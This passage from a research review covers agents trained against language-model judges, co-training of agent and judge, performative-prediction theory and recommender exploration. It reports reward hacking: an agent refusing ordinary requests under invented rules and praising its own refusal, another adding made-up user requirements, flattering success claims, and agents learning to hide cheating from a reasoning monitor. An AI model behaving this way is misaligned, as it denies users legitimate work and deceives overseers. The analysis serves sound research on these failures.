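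The agent with the most striking results had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about habits that lead to success. It cited an invented rule against the request and added text praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected by hand. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it, but the judge still failed to catch it.

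The same agent did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1. It beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time on creative writing, ranking above Gemini 2.5. Another agent, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, added made-up requirements to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and could then mark down the competing answer for not meeting them.

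The refusing agent's high scores did not reflect quality, since an unnecessary refusal is useless to the person who asked. What the other agents had learned is less clear, and some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement. Human ratings could settle that, but another language model's approval can't, because the gold judge and GPT-4.1 both gave the refusing agent high scores. Comparing the training judge's scores with the gold judge's would have flagged the agents trained by non-reasoning judges but missed the one that refused.

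Ordinary tests of the judges did not reveal the problem either. On a fixed set of answers, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately, using rubrics written by the gold judge, got 89.7. But agents trained with the second judge ended up with poor scores from the gold judge. A fixed set contains few of the answers that an agent discovers after hundreds of optimization steps.

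The reasoning judges had learned by copying the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as often as before (85.1 against 85.9), but agents trained on its scores no longer did well with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. Copying that reasoning may also have raised the agents' scores by passing on the gold judge's blind spots, so that an answer which fooled the small judge also fooled the gold judge.

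### Scores for the parts and quality of the whole

Agents can still exploit a judge that has to check specific points in a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked the results with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three checking models. In medicine, the rejected share grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typical errors were giving full credit when an answer met only half of a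 two-part criterion, or treating a mention of the right topic as the required claim.

The strong judge did not solve the other problem. On medical questions, the three checking models chose the trained agent's answers over the original model's 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by about 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

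The reversal probably happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or subtly false. Both verdicts came from language models, so neither can establish which answers were actually better. Still, the reversal shows that a judge can apply a rubric well while the agent's answers get worse by that judge's own overall assessment.

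Large developers also encounter exploitation when they train their own systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that learns to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a web page, will show after an action. During training, the model began inserting praise into its predictions, such as statements that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The developers combined the judge's scores with results from programs that check correctness, at a ratio of nine to one, and told the judge to require exact matches where the right output was fully determined. They report that the program checks effectively reduced the problem, but such checks are available only where some answers can be verified.

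Some gains do remain when other judges score the results. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained an agent to rewrite search queries, with a reward that combined retrieval results and a rubric based on experts' knowledge. A separate, fixed model then answered the question from the passages the query found. Two judges from different model families also scored those answers higher without using the rubric.

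Given the Arena-Hard result, agreement between two language models is weak evidence, but here the agent did not write the text they graded. It could raise the scores only through the passages it retrieved, so it had far less room to use flattery or invented rules.

### Fewer kinds of answer

An agent that gives ever fewer kinds of answer is the nearest parallel to a recommender that shows ever fewer items. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge always gives one good story 8.1 and another 8.0, the agent gets the highest average score by writing only the first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing average reward is enough to concentrate a system on a few outcomes.

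A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down but often doesn't prevent it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works out the case of two possible answers, $A$ and $B$, when a share $p$ of people prefer $A$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under a reward learned from those preferences satisfies

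$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer $A$. With $\beta = 0.1$, at the strong end of the usual range, the odds of $A$ become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. A single round of optimization against a fixed reward is enough to make the answers this uniform, whereas choices in the simulation by Chaney and her co-authors became more uniform over many rounds of retraining.

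In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a fixed reward model that scored answers to everyday requests. They sampled repeatedly from each agent and counted the answers that differed in meaning. GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.95 to 2.31 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The models' win rates on a standard benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32% to 49% and from 45% to 73%, respectively. Variety in wording hardly changed, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the narrowing.

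Imitating examples, as well as training on rewards, can make a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released it after each stage of training. One line of models lost 62% of its variety in meaning when it learned to imitate answers from two other models, before any training on preferences or rewards. Another lost 38% at the imitation stage and a further 23% when it trained on preferences, some of them supplied by a GPT model. The later reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, not a judge, and made little difference on average. Much of the sameness in a finished chatbot may therefore come from the examples it imitated.

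Collapse is not guaranteed, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, outputs can also be more varied than the texts they are meant to resemble.

Some narrowing is also desirable, because an agent that stops giving wrong answers will give a smaller range of answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Creative writing lost about 63% of its variety, yet a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. Individually, the trained models' stories may well be better, since the original model had no training in following requests. But a judge that sees only one story from each model can't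 detect the similarity that a reader would notice after asking for several.

An agent whose answers are narrowing can appear to be learning. In Wang's experiment, the answers that agents produced during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings. The agents generated those answers by random sampling, whereas the accuracy figures in the table come from always taking the most probable next word. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger agent's sampled answers were 23 percentage points more accurate on test problems, but the answers it gave by taking the most probable words had improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The agent had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. The same thing happened early in training with the correct-answer reward, so such narrowing alone doesn't show that an agent is exploiting its judge.

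Li and colleagues also showed that an agent does not have to lose variety to score well. They multiplied each answer's reward by a measure of how much that answer differed in meaning from the others in its group. The 8-billion-parameter model then gave 5.49 distinct answers on average, slightly more than before training, and its win rate rose to 55%, compared with 49% under ordinary GRPO. One of their examples was a request for a single shop to try for a leather wallet. The original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon all four times. After training with the variety reward, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

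## What happens when the judge is retrained alongside the agent

Developers can respond to an agent that exploits a fixed judge's mistakes by repeatedly retraining the judge on the agent's answers. Each system in the feedback loop then learns from data the other has shaped. The judge may learn to detect the agent's exploits or to reward them.

### How developers update a judge

The most direct method is to label the agent's latest answers and train the judge on those labels. The labels can come from people, a program that checks answers, or a stronger model.

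Developers can also use a single network as both agent and judge, as with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, so that every update to one changes the other. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes "self-rewarding" systems, which take this idea furthest. The model writes answers, judges them and then trains on its own judgments.

Instead of retraining the judge's weights, developers can rewrite its rubric or prompt, which takes less compute. Another language model can do the rewriting, and a person can read the new version and see what changed, which isn't possible with new weights.

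In adversarial training, the judge learns from the agent's attempts to fool it. For example, the judge may learn to distinguish a set of good answers from the agent's answers, while the agent learns to write answers that the judge mistakes for the good ones. Once the agent's answers match the good ones in length and layout, the judge can no longer use those features to tell them apart and has to find less superficial differences.

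After their agents fooled even strong judges, Liu and colleagues called for developers to keep improving their judges through adversarial training, new prompts and rubrics, and panels of several judges. They left testing these ideas to future work.

### Does a fixed judge go stale?

The main argument for updating the judge is that the agent's answers drift away from those the judge was trained on. The reward model for Meta's character chatbot, for example, went out of date quickly.

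*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the remedy in simulation, using a "gold" reward model in place of the people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Retraining the agent's reward model over several rounds reduced overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. But the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared completely. The most robust approach was to restart the agent from its original weights in each round. A restarted agent can't carry over habits learned from an earlier reward model's mistakes, but restarting also limited how much training could improve the agent.

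Judges do not always go stale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small agent using a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. Across the 25,600 answers in each training run, the judge's probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. Neither judge had been calibrated on this agent's answers, yet the gap between reward and truth stayed flat as the answers changed, and the average reward never rose above the agent's true accuracy. The runs were short, with only twice as many answers as the *Autorubric* demonstration, and the answers could be checked against a key. The result still suggests that developers should measure whether a judge has gone stale rather than assume it.

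Updating the judge also has drawbacks. If the average score rises from 6 to 7 after an update, the agent may have improved or the new judge may be more lenient. Training with a better judge may also lead the agent to hide its mistakes better. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which a monitor detected a coding agent's cheating by reading its written reasoning. When the researchers used the monitor's verdict in training, agents could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning.

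### Where repeated retraining ends up

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the theory for such loops. It studies predictions that change what they predict. In its example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the resulting loans, the new model leads to new rates, which affect the next set of loans.

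Let $x$ stand for the model's settings, $D(x)$ for the data that results from using a model with those settings, and $\ell(z;x)$ for the loss, or penalty, on one data point $z$. Each round of retraining picks the settings that do best on the latest data:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(x_t)}\big[\ell(z;x)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best response to the data it induces:

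$$x_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(x_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;x)\big].$$

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once the data had responded:

$$x_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(x)}\big[\ell(z;x)\big].$$

We check for stability by holding the data fixed and seeing whether other settings would do better, but to find the optimum, we let the data change with each setting we try.

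Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss must curve upward around its minimum with strength at least $\gamma$, so that there is a single best response, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if the data do not react too strongly to the model.

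### A worked example

Suppose $x$ is how confident an agent's essays sound and $z$ is how much the judge rewards confidence. The agent's loss is

$$\ell(z;x) = -zx + \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the reward for sounding confident, with a minus sign because training minimizes the loss. The second penalizes moving away from the starting style, $x = 0$. A judge retrained on more confident essays rewards confidence more, so $z$ rises with $x$, averaging $1 + 0.25x$.

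For any given judge, the agent's best response is to set $x$ equal to the average of $z$. The agent starts at 0, and the judge's average is 1, so the agent moves to 1. Retraining raises the average to 1.25, and the agent moves there. The next value is 1.3125, and the sequence converges to 4/3, where the agent and the judge's average match because $1 + 0.25 \times 4/3 = 4/3$. If only the average of $z$ shifts, and not its spread, then $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The condition for convergence holds easily, and each round leaves a quarter of the remaining distance to 4/3.

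But 4/3 is not the performative optimum. Once the judge has responded, the agent's average loss is

$$-(1+0.25x)\,x + \frac{x^2}{2} = -x + \frac{x^2}{4},$$

which is lowest at $x = 2$. The agent would get a higher reward there because its own essays would have taught the judge to like confidence more. Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to this point, since at each step the agent treats the current judge as given. Even if the agent started at 2, it would move to 1.5, then 1.375, and back towards 4/3. To stay at 2, it would have to take account of its influence on the judge, much as the long-term recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues gained engagement by changing its users' tastes.

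Neither calculation has included what people want. Suppose they value the essays at $0.5x - x^2/2$, so that more confidence improves an essay up to $x = 0.5$ and makes it worse beyond that.

| $x$ | What is special about it | Agent's net reward, once the judge has responded | Value to people |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | Best for people | 0.44 | 0.125 |
| 4/3 | Performatively stable | 0.89 | −0.22 |
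| 2 | Performatively optimal | 1.00 | −1.00 |

People are worse off at the optimum than at the stable point, and worse off at either than with the original essays, which have a value of 0. If they had valued the essays at $3x - x^2/2$ instead, they would have preferred 2 to 4/3, but the agent's training would have been the same. A developer who sees the scores and the judge settle down therefore has evidence that training has converged, but not that the result is optimal or that people value it.

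Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, stable points and optima are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the data. In the example, if $x$ has to stay between 0 and 2, this bound is 1 and the actual distance is 2/3. The bound is useful to someone who cares about the loss itself, such as the bank, but it doesn't help when the loss leaves out what people care about.

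Small changes to the example produce different behaviour. If the average of $z$ were $1 + 1.25x$, retraining would move the agent's $x$ from 0 to 1, 2.25, 3.81 and on without limit, much as users' interests drift in the DeepMind model. If it were $1 + 0.6x$, retraining would settle at 2.5, but there would be no optimum, because a higher $x$ would always bring more reward once the judge had adjusted. So a loop can converge even when an agent that looked further ahead would keep raising $x$ indefinitely.

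Retraining can also cycle instead of settling. *Performative Prediction* gives another example, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 indefinitely. Something similar could happen if developers responded to long-winded answers with a rubric that rewarded brevity, then found the new answers too short and reversed the change.

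This theory describes possible outcomes better than it predicts which one will occur. The theorem requires a loss with a simple bowl shape, which large neural networks don't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails, though it still may. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But a judge that developers update from its previous version is still influenced by every agent it has learned from, so the same agent could face different judges depending on what came before.

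### Three failures and their causes

An agent and a judge form a two-sided loop only if the agent's outputs change the judge and the judge's scores change the agent. Three studies from 2026 describe failures in self-improving systems, but none of them tests such a loop, so they don't show that retraining a judge alongside an agent fails.

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. In one version, the model learned by GRPO from the results of running its programs against tests. In the other, it also used those programs to learn evaluation, by picking the better of two programs and repairing programs that had failed. The training weighted repair 20 times as heavily as comparison. Both tasks updated the same adapter, a set of added parameters about 1% the size of the model.

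After five rounds, the model with the extra lessons solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a separate benchmark, on an average attempt. The model trained only on test results solved 79.6%, the same as before training. The gap is about four of the 164 problems, and each version was run only once, so it could be chance. The change in the model's behaviour was much clearer. With the extra lessons, a standard measure of how far its outputs had moved from the original model's was about 34 times as large, and the average length of the programs used in training fell from 185 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 95. By the sixth round, its success rate on the training problems had risen to 69.6%, its best result, but its HumanEval score was still below where it had started.

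Batjargal and Tomuro call this single-adapter drift. They suggest that the different tasks pulled the shared weights in incompatible directions. That is a fair reading, but the extra training also meant more updates, and they did not test the effect of those separately. A corrupted judge can't have caused the drift, because the tests set the reward throughout and the model's opinion of a program never affected its own score. The result is a warning only about putting agent and judge in the same weights, and an indirect one, because most of the extra training was in repair.

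In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve together with a "skill bank", a collection of written instructions that the agent consults. The agent trains with the current bank, and the system keeps changes to the bank if they help the current agent. They took agents and banks from four such methods, in six combinations of method and benchmark, then froze each agent and had a language model rewrite the instructions in its bank. Some rewrites kept the meaning, some left out steps or added irrelevant material, and some gave bad advice.

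Under the most damaging rewrites, success fell 5 to 13 percentage points below its peak, erasing 52% to 93% of the gain from the bank. Any agent that follows instructions will do worse with bad ones, so the rewrites that kept the meaning are more informative. In one setting, they alone lowered success by 10.9 points from a peak of 50.3%. In five of the six settings, agents became more sensitive to at least one kind of rewrite as training went on.

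Feng and colleagues explain this with a proof that, if the system always keeps the version of the bank that works best for the current agent, no rewrite it considered can improve the result. This is nearly true by definition, but it helps explain why the score developers normally report, for an agent with the exact bank it trained with, is flattering. None of the rewrites that Feng and colleagues tested raised success by more than chance could explain.

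Here the adaptation does run both ways, but between the agent and a set of instructions rather than a judge. Task success determines the reward, and the agents improved greatly at their tasks, one of them from 5.2% to 88.8%. The failure is overspecialization, and something similar could plausibly happen with a judge. An agent trained alongside one judge for a long time might depend on quirks in the judge's rubric. Developers could check by rewording the rubric without changing its meaning and seeing whether the agent's scores fall.

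The third study, Wahi's (2026) *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of commercial use of systems in which one language model rewrites another's prompt to raise a score. In one system, a judge rated code quality on a five-point scale, and the system rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. The judge's ratings exactly matched the human ratings on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

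Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to the small subset, which is probably part of the explanation. But people had rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model that Wahi's team had tuned to match human ratings labeled the other 39. If the 15 directories used for tuning are the ones that people rated, as seems likely, the judge agreed with about 12 of the 15 human labels and 16 of the model's 39 labels (41%). Some or all of the drop could therefore reflect differences between the model's labels and those people would have given.

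Over six rounds of changes to the judge's prompt, rewriting the rubric also did little to improve agreement. The original rubric gave 46.3% agreement on the full set. Stricter definitions, limits on the score for code with known defects, and instructions to check the work step by step left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after, with the rubric's wording unchanged. That is a difference of five directories, and all the results come from single runs with one family of models, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

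In an early prototype of software that revises a judge automatically, the model rewriting the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings that the software could read, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The experts' ratings happened to be closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the placeholder as its best version, and a person noticed the problem later.

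In these examples the judge changed, but not in response to an agent, because the code it was rating already existed. Wahi also describes a system that changed the agent instead, rewriting its prompt so that every explanation contained terms the judge scored highly. This raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. This is ordinary exploitation of a weak judge, which also happens when the judge is fixed. Wahi's results are good evidence that tuning a judge on a few examples can give a false sense of its quality, but not that an agent and a judge will make each other worse.

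### Two-sided loops that worked

Retraining the judge alongside the agent has worked well in several real systems. In each of them, something outside the training loop limited how far the agent and the judge could drift together.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training with a set of reference answers. The judge receives a question and an answer, but not the agent's reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set rather than the agent. The agent's reward is that probability, or zero if the answer is in the wrong format. The judge trains on the agent's latest answers while the agent trains, so both change during the feedback loop.

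Experiments tested the method on three tasks with checkable answers, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, and the method's agents were scored with the checks but not trained on them. With large enough judges and enough training, these agents did as well as agents trained directly on the checks. On a task of writing a short piece of code to reach a target number, a judge with 32 billion parameters led to better results than training on the checks after 4,000 steps.

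The comparison slightly favors the new method. Bou and colleagues trained these agents for longer than the ones that learned from checks, and they reported the best accuracy each reached on held-out problems. Developers without an answer key couldn't tell when an agent had reached its best accuracy. Even so, an agent can't multiply four-digit numbers correctly by flattering the judge, and the judge had no rule for multiplication to apply. Its feedback must have contained useful information about what correct answers look like.

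The reference answers probably keep this loop from drifting. Retraining can change which features the judge relies on, but in every round the judge has to recognize answers from the same fixed set. If the agent's answers became indistinguishable from them, no judge could do better than giving every answer a probability of about 50%. The average score is therefore a poor measure of progress, and an agent could improve for thousands of steps without a lasting rise in its reward.

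Bou and colleagues also had to stop the judge from improving too fast. A judge that can always spot the agent's answers scores them all near zero, which gives the agent little to learn from. So after a warm-up period, the system skipped most of the judge's updates whenever its recent accuracy was above a threshold. In their last experiment they added two more safeguards. The judge also trained on some of the agent's older answers, so that it wouldn't forget tricks it had already learned to detect, and the version that gave out rewards followed the newly trained version gradually:

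$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the newly trained judge's weights, $\bar\phi$ is the weights of the judge that sets the reward, and $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. A small $\tau$ means that no single update can change the reward much. In the terms of *Performative Prediction*, this should make the judge less sensitive to the agent in the short run, although a slow judge can still end up in the same place.

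That last experiment had no checkable answers. The agent received only the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and wrote an abstract for it. Both human scientists and a panel of language-model judges found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading commercial models. The human result is valuable because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it measures resemblance to real abstracts rather than quality. If real abstracts have common faults, such as overstating how important the research is, an agent trained this way will learn them too.

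In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent supply part of its own reward. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of how the task is going and rates it positive, neutral or negative. The system adds 0.1, 0 or −0.1 for these ratings to the reward from the environment, which is typically 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The agent and its internal judge share all their weights.

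In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, each attempt can last up to 15 steps. An agent that rated every step as positive could collect 1.5 points from its own ratings, more than it would get for buying the right product. The researchers therefore introduced this internal reward in stages. For the first 40 of 100 training steps, the agent used its assessments to choose actions but got no reward for them. The weight on the internal reward then rose to its full value, stayed there for 20 training steps and fell back towards zero, so that the environment's reward dominated at the end of training.

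With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the timing mattered a good deal:

| Training on WebShop | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| Environment reward only, no self-assessment | 32.0% |
| Self-assessment with full internal reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Self-assessment with no internal reward | 49.2% |
| Internal reward phased in but never phased out | 53.2% |
| Internal reward phased in and out | 56.3% |

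The agent did worse when its self-assessment counted from the start than when it never counted. This is the cleanest evidence here that a two-sided loop can amplify a judge's early mistakes, because only the schedule changed between runs. The agent, judge and task stayed the same. The experiments also support letting the judge learn. When the researchers instead trained the small model in advance to imitate a much larger model's assessments, using it for rewards made later training unstable. They attributed this to staleness, because the small model had learned from a fixed set of attempts that no longer resembled what the agent was doing.

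Science questions are harder to ground in this way because they often have no environment that reports success. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to answer such questions and to propose ways of checking the answers, such as working backwards from the result or testing it against a physical law. A much larger model, which never changed, applied each proposed check to each answer and returned a pass or a fail.

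The model first trained on 4,000 questions with known answers, then on up to 30,000 without known answers. In this second stage, the reward for an answer was the share of checks it passed, and checks earned reward partly for passing the answers that most other checks passed. He and colleagues point out that the model could propose checks so easy that every answer passes, such as whether the answer is in the right format. All its answers would then get full marks, and the scores could no longer separate good answers from bad. To discourage this, they also rewarded the model for proposing checks that differed from one another but stayed on topic.

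The gains were modest. One 8-billion-parameter model went from 61.6% to 65.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 63.2% to 64.3% on MMLU-Pro, a much larger and broader test. Both tests were scored against answer keys that were not used in training, so the gains are real improvements and not just the result of more lenient scoring by the judge.

When He and colleagues skipped the first stage of *Sci-CoE*, which uses known answers, the model did much worse, and on several benchmarks it fell below its starting score. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a similar result for another method, URPO, in which rewards that a model generated entirely by itself often failed to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data remained necessary. These results come closest to showing that an ungrounded loop between agent and judge fails, but even without its first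 stage, *Sci-CoE* still used a large external model to apply the checks.

How much grounding is enough is less clear. He and colleagues got an overall improvement from the first stage with as few as 400 questions that had known answers. Bou and colleagues supplied a reference answer for every training question, and the shopping agent received a success or failure signal after every attempt. None of these studies varied the amount of outside evidence over a long run to see when the agent and the judge began to drift.

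## What exploration repairs and what it exposes

Exploration means deliberately showing items that the current policy would pass over. It collects evidence that a recommender's usual loop leaves out. If the recommender in the cookery example had shown an astronomy video on a random 5% of visits, 1,000 visits would have produced about 50 showings. At the user's true click rate of 30%, those showings would have produced about 15 clicks, enough for the recommender to start correcting its estimate of that rate.

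A recommender might explore to learn about unseen items, to keep what people see varied, or to find something that earns more clicks than the current favourite. Exploration that serves one of these aims may not serve the others. Suppose thousands of showings have established that a user clicks on cookery 31% of the time and astronomy 30%. Showing astronomy again would reveal little and earn no extra clicks, so a recommender that explores only for knowledge or clicks will show cookery nearly every time unless a separate rule requires variety.

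The simplest way to explore is to add random noise to the ranking, which spends as much effort on familiar items as on unfamiliar ones. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) and Thompson sampling, both of which appeared in the DeepMind simulation, concentrate on what the system is unsure about. Jiang and colleagues used a version of UCB that ranks item $a$ at step $t$ by

$$\hat c_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left(1+t\ln^2 t\right)}{T_a}},$$

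where $\hat c_a$ is the item's observed click rate and $T_a$ is the number of times users have seen it. If cookery has 300 clicks from 1,000 showings and astronomy has 2 from 10, cookery scores about 0.45 and astronomy about 1.67, so astronomy comes next. Its bonus shrinks as the showings add up. Thompson sampling, which ranks items by random draws of their click rates, would pick astronomy about 31% of the time with the same record.

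Language models usually explore by sampling words more randomly, or are given a small bonus for keeping their probabilities spread out. The bonus may have little effect. *EEPO* (2025) reports that a model training with GRPO on mathematics lost much of its randomness within the first few steps despite such a bonus.

### Splitting the videos as well as the users

The strongest evidence that exploration helps a real recommender comes from *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study on a short-video platform with billions of users. The paper explains why ordinary A/B tests tend to miss the benefit. In these tests, some users get a recommender that explores and others don't, but both groups' recommendations come from the same pool of videos. If exploration helps an unknown video find its audience, that video can then be recommended to everyone. The comparison group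 therefore benefits too, even though only the exploring group had to sit through less promising videos.

Scale is also a problem. If 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, their clicks are spread too thinly to change it much.

Su and her co-authors therefore split the videos as well as the users. One group of 5% of users saw only one 5% slice of the catalogue, and a comparison group of the same size saw only a different 5% slice. The exploring group's recommender reserved some places for videos that were new or had received little attention. A video lost its reserved place once it had enough positive interactions, and then had to compete normally. The researchers counted only what happened after that, so the extra showings from exploration couldn't by themselves make a video look successful.

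Over seven days, exploration more than doubled the number of videos that passed 100 positive interactions. Over three months, it raised the number passing 10,000 by 48%, the number passing 1 million by 51% and the number passing 10 million by 54%. The similar increase at each level suggests that exploration found future hits as well as minor successes. The short-term gap between the groups also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that became popular. But viewers have limited time, so some of these gains presumably drew attention away from other videos.

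Having more successful videos does not necessarily make viewers happier, so the researchers tested the link by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. They kept constant the number of videos that the ranking stage considered. The platform then had fewer satisfied daily users, meaning people who were active that day and whose interactions a model of survey responses predicted to be satisfying. Hiding more videos caused a larger drop, and the drop grew over the four weeks.

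Su and her co-authors infer from this that enlarging the pool of discoverable videos would make users more satisfied. That is plausible, but their experiment shrank the pool. Hiding videos at random removes established favourites along with obscure ones, and a viewer may miss an old favourite more than they would enjoy a new discovery. The researchers also warn that the benefit may level off as the pool grows.

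Another of their experiments comes closer to the cookery problem. They trained one model only on data from users whose recommender explored and another only on data from users whose recommender didn't. Both models then served users in the ordinary way, with no exploration. The model with the exploratory data was less uncertain in its predictions and left users more satisfied, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Since only the training data differed, this is good evidence that a log from the usual policy leaves out things worth knowing. (In an ordinary test both models would have learned from the same pooled log, which hides the difference.)

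The platform also tried a form of Thompson sampling that estimates uncertainty from the last layer of the ranking network. Over six weeks, positive interactions with recent videos rose by 1% to 3%, and the number of topics each user responded well to rose by 1.25%. Satisfaction also rose in an ordinary A/B test, so such tests don't always miss the benefit of exploration. But when the researchers split the videos as well as the users, this method increased the number of videos passing 100 or 1,000 interactions by 5% to 6%, far less than the reserved places did.

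Later work mostly extends this to creators and to more of the recommendation process. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that Kwai, a short-video platform with over 100 million users, splits creators and users together for the same reason, and that its experiments increased exposure for new videos without lowering measured user satisfaction. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models how the strength of exploration trades users' short-term satisfaction against creators' willingness to keep producing. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how Pinterest now explores at every stage of its system, but leaves the long-term value to creators for future work. In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Netflix proposes using exploration to separate how good a title is from how well the recommender has served it.

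### How a little noise can speed up drift

These experiments measured how exploration affected the catalogue, the recommendation model and users' satisfaction, but not whether it changed users' tastes. In the DeepMind model, where tastes do change, a little exploration can make things worse.

Jiang and colleagues took the Oracle, which knows the user's exact interests, and added a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each interest before ranking the items. They tried values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 10 over 20,000 steps. The user's interests drifted faster with a little noise than with none, but the drift slowed as the noise increased further.

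A small example shows why. Suppose the page has room for one video. The user's interest in video A is 1 and moves by 0.001 with each showing. The user's interest in video B is only 0.5 but moves by 0.01. Without noise, the Oracle always shows A. With noise of up to 1 in either direction, B initially ranks above A about 28% of the time. Those showings raise interest in B until it overtakes A, and from then on the user's interests can drift up to ten times as fast as with A alone.

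If the noise is as large as 10, the two videos start out with almost equal chances. B is still shown, but so are A and, in a catalogue of 100 videos, all the others, so no single interest can grow very fast. This protection is temporary because the noise has a fixed size while the interests can keep growing. Once B leads A by more than 20, noise of up to 10 can no longer change their order.

The small amount of noise helped the recommender find the items that respond most strongly to being shown, which were also the items causing the most drift. The same can happen to an agent if the highest-scoring answers are the ones its judge scores incorrectly.

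### Which of a judge's flaws an agent finds first

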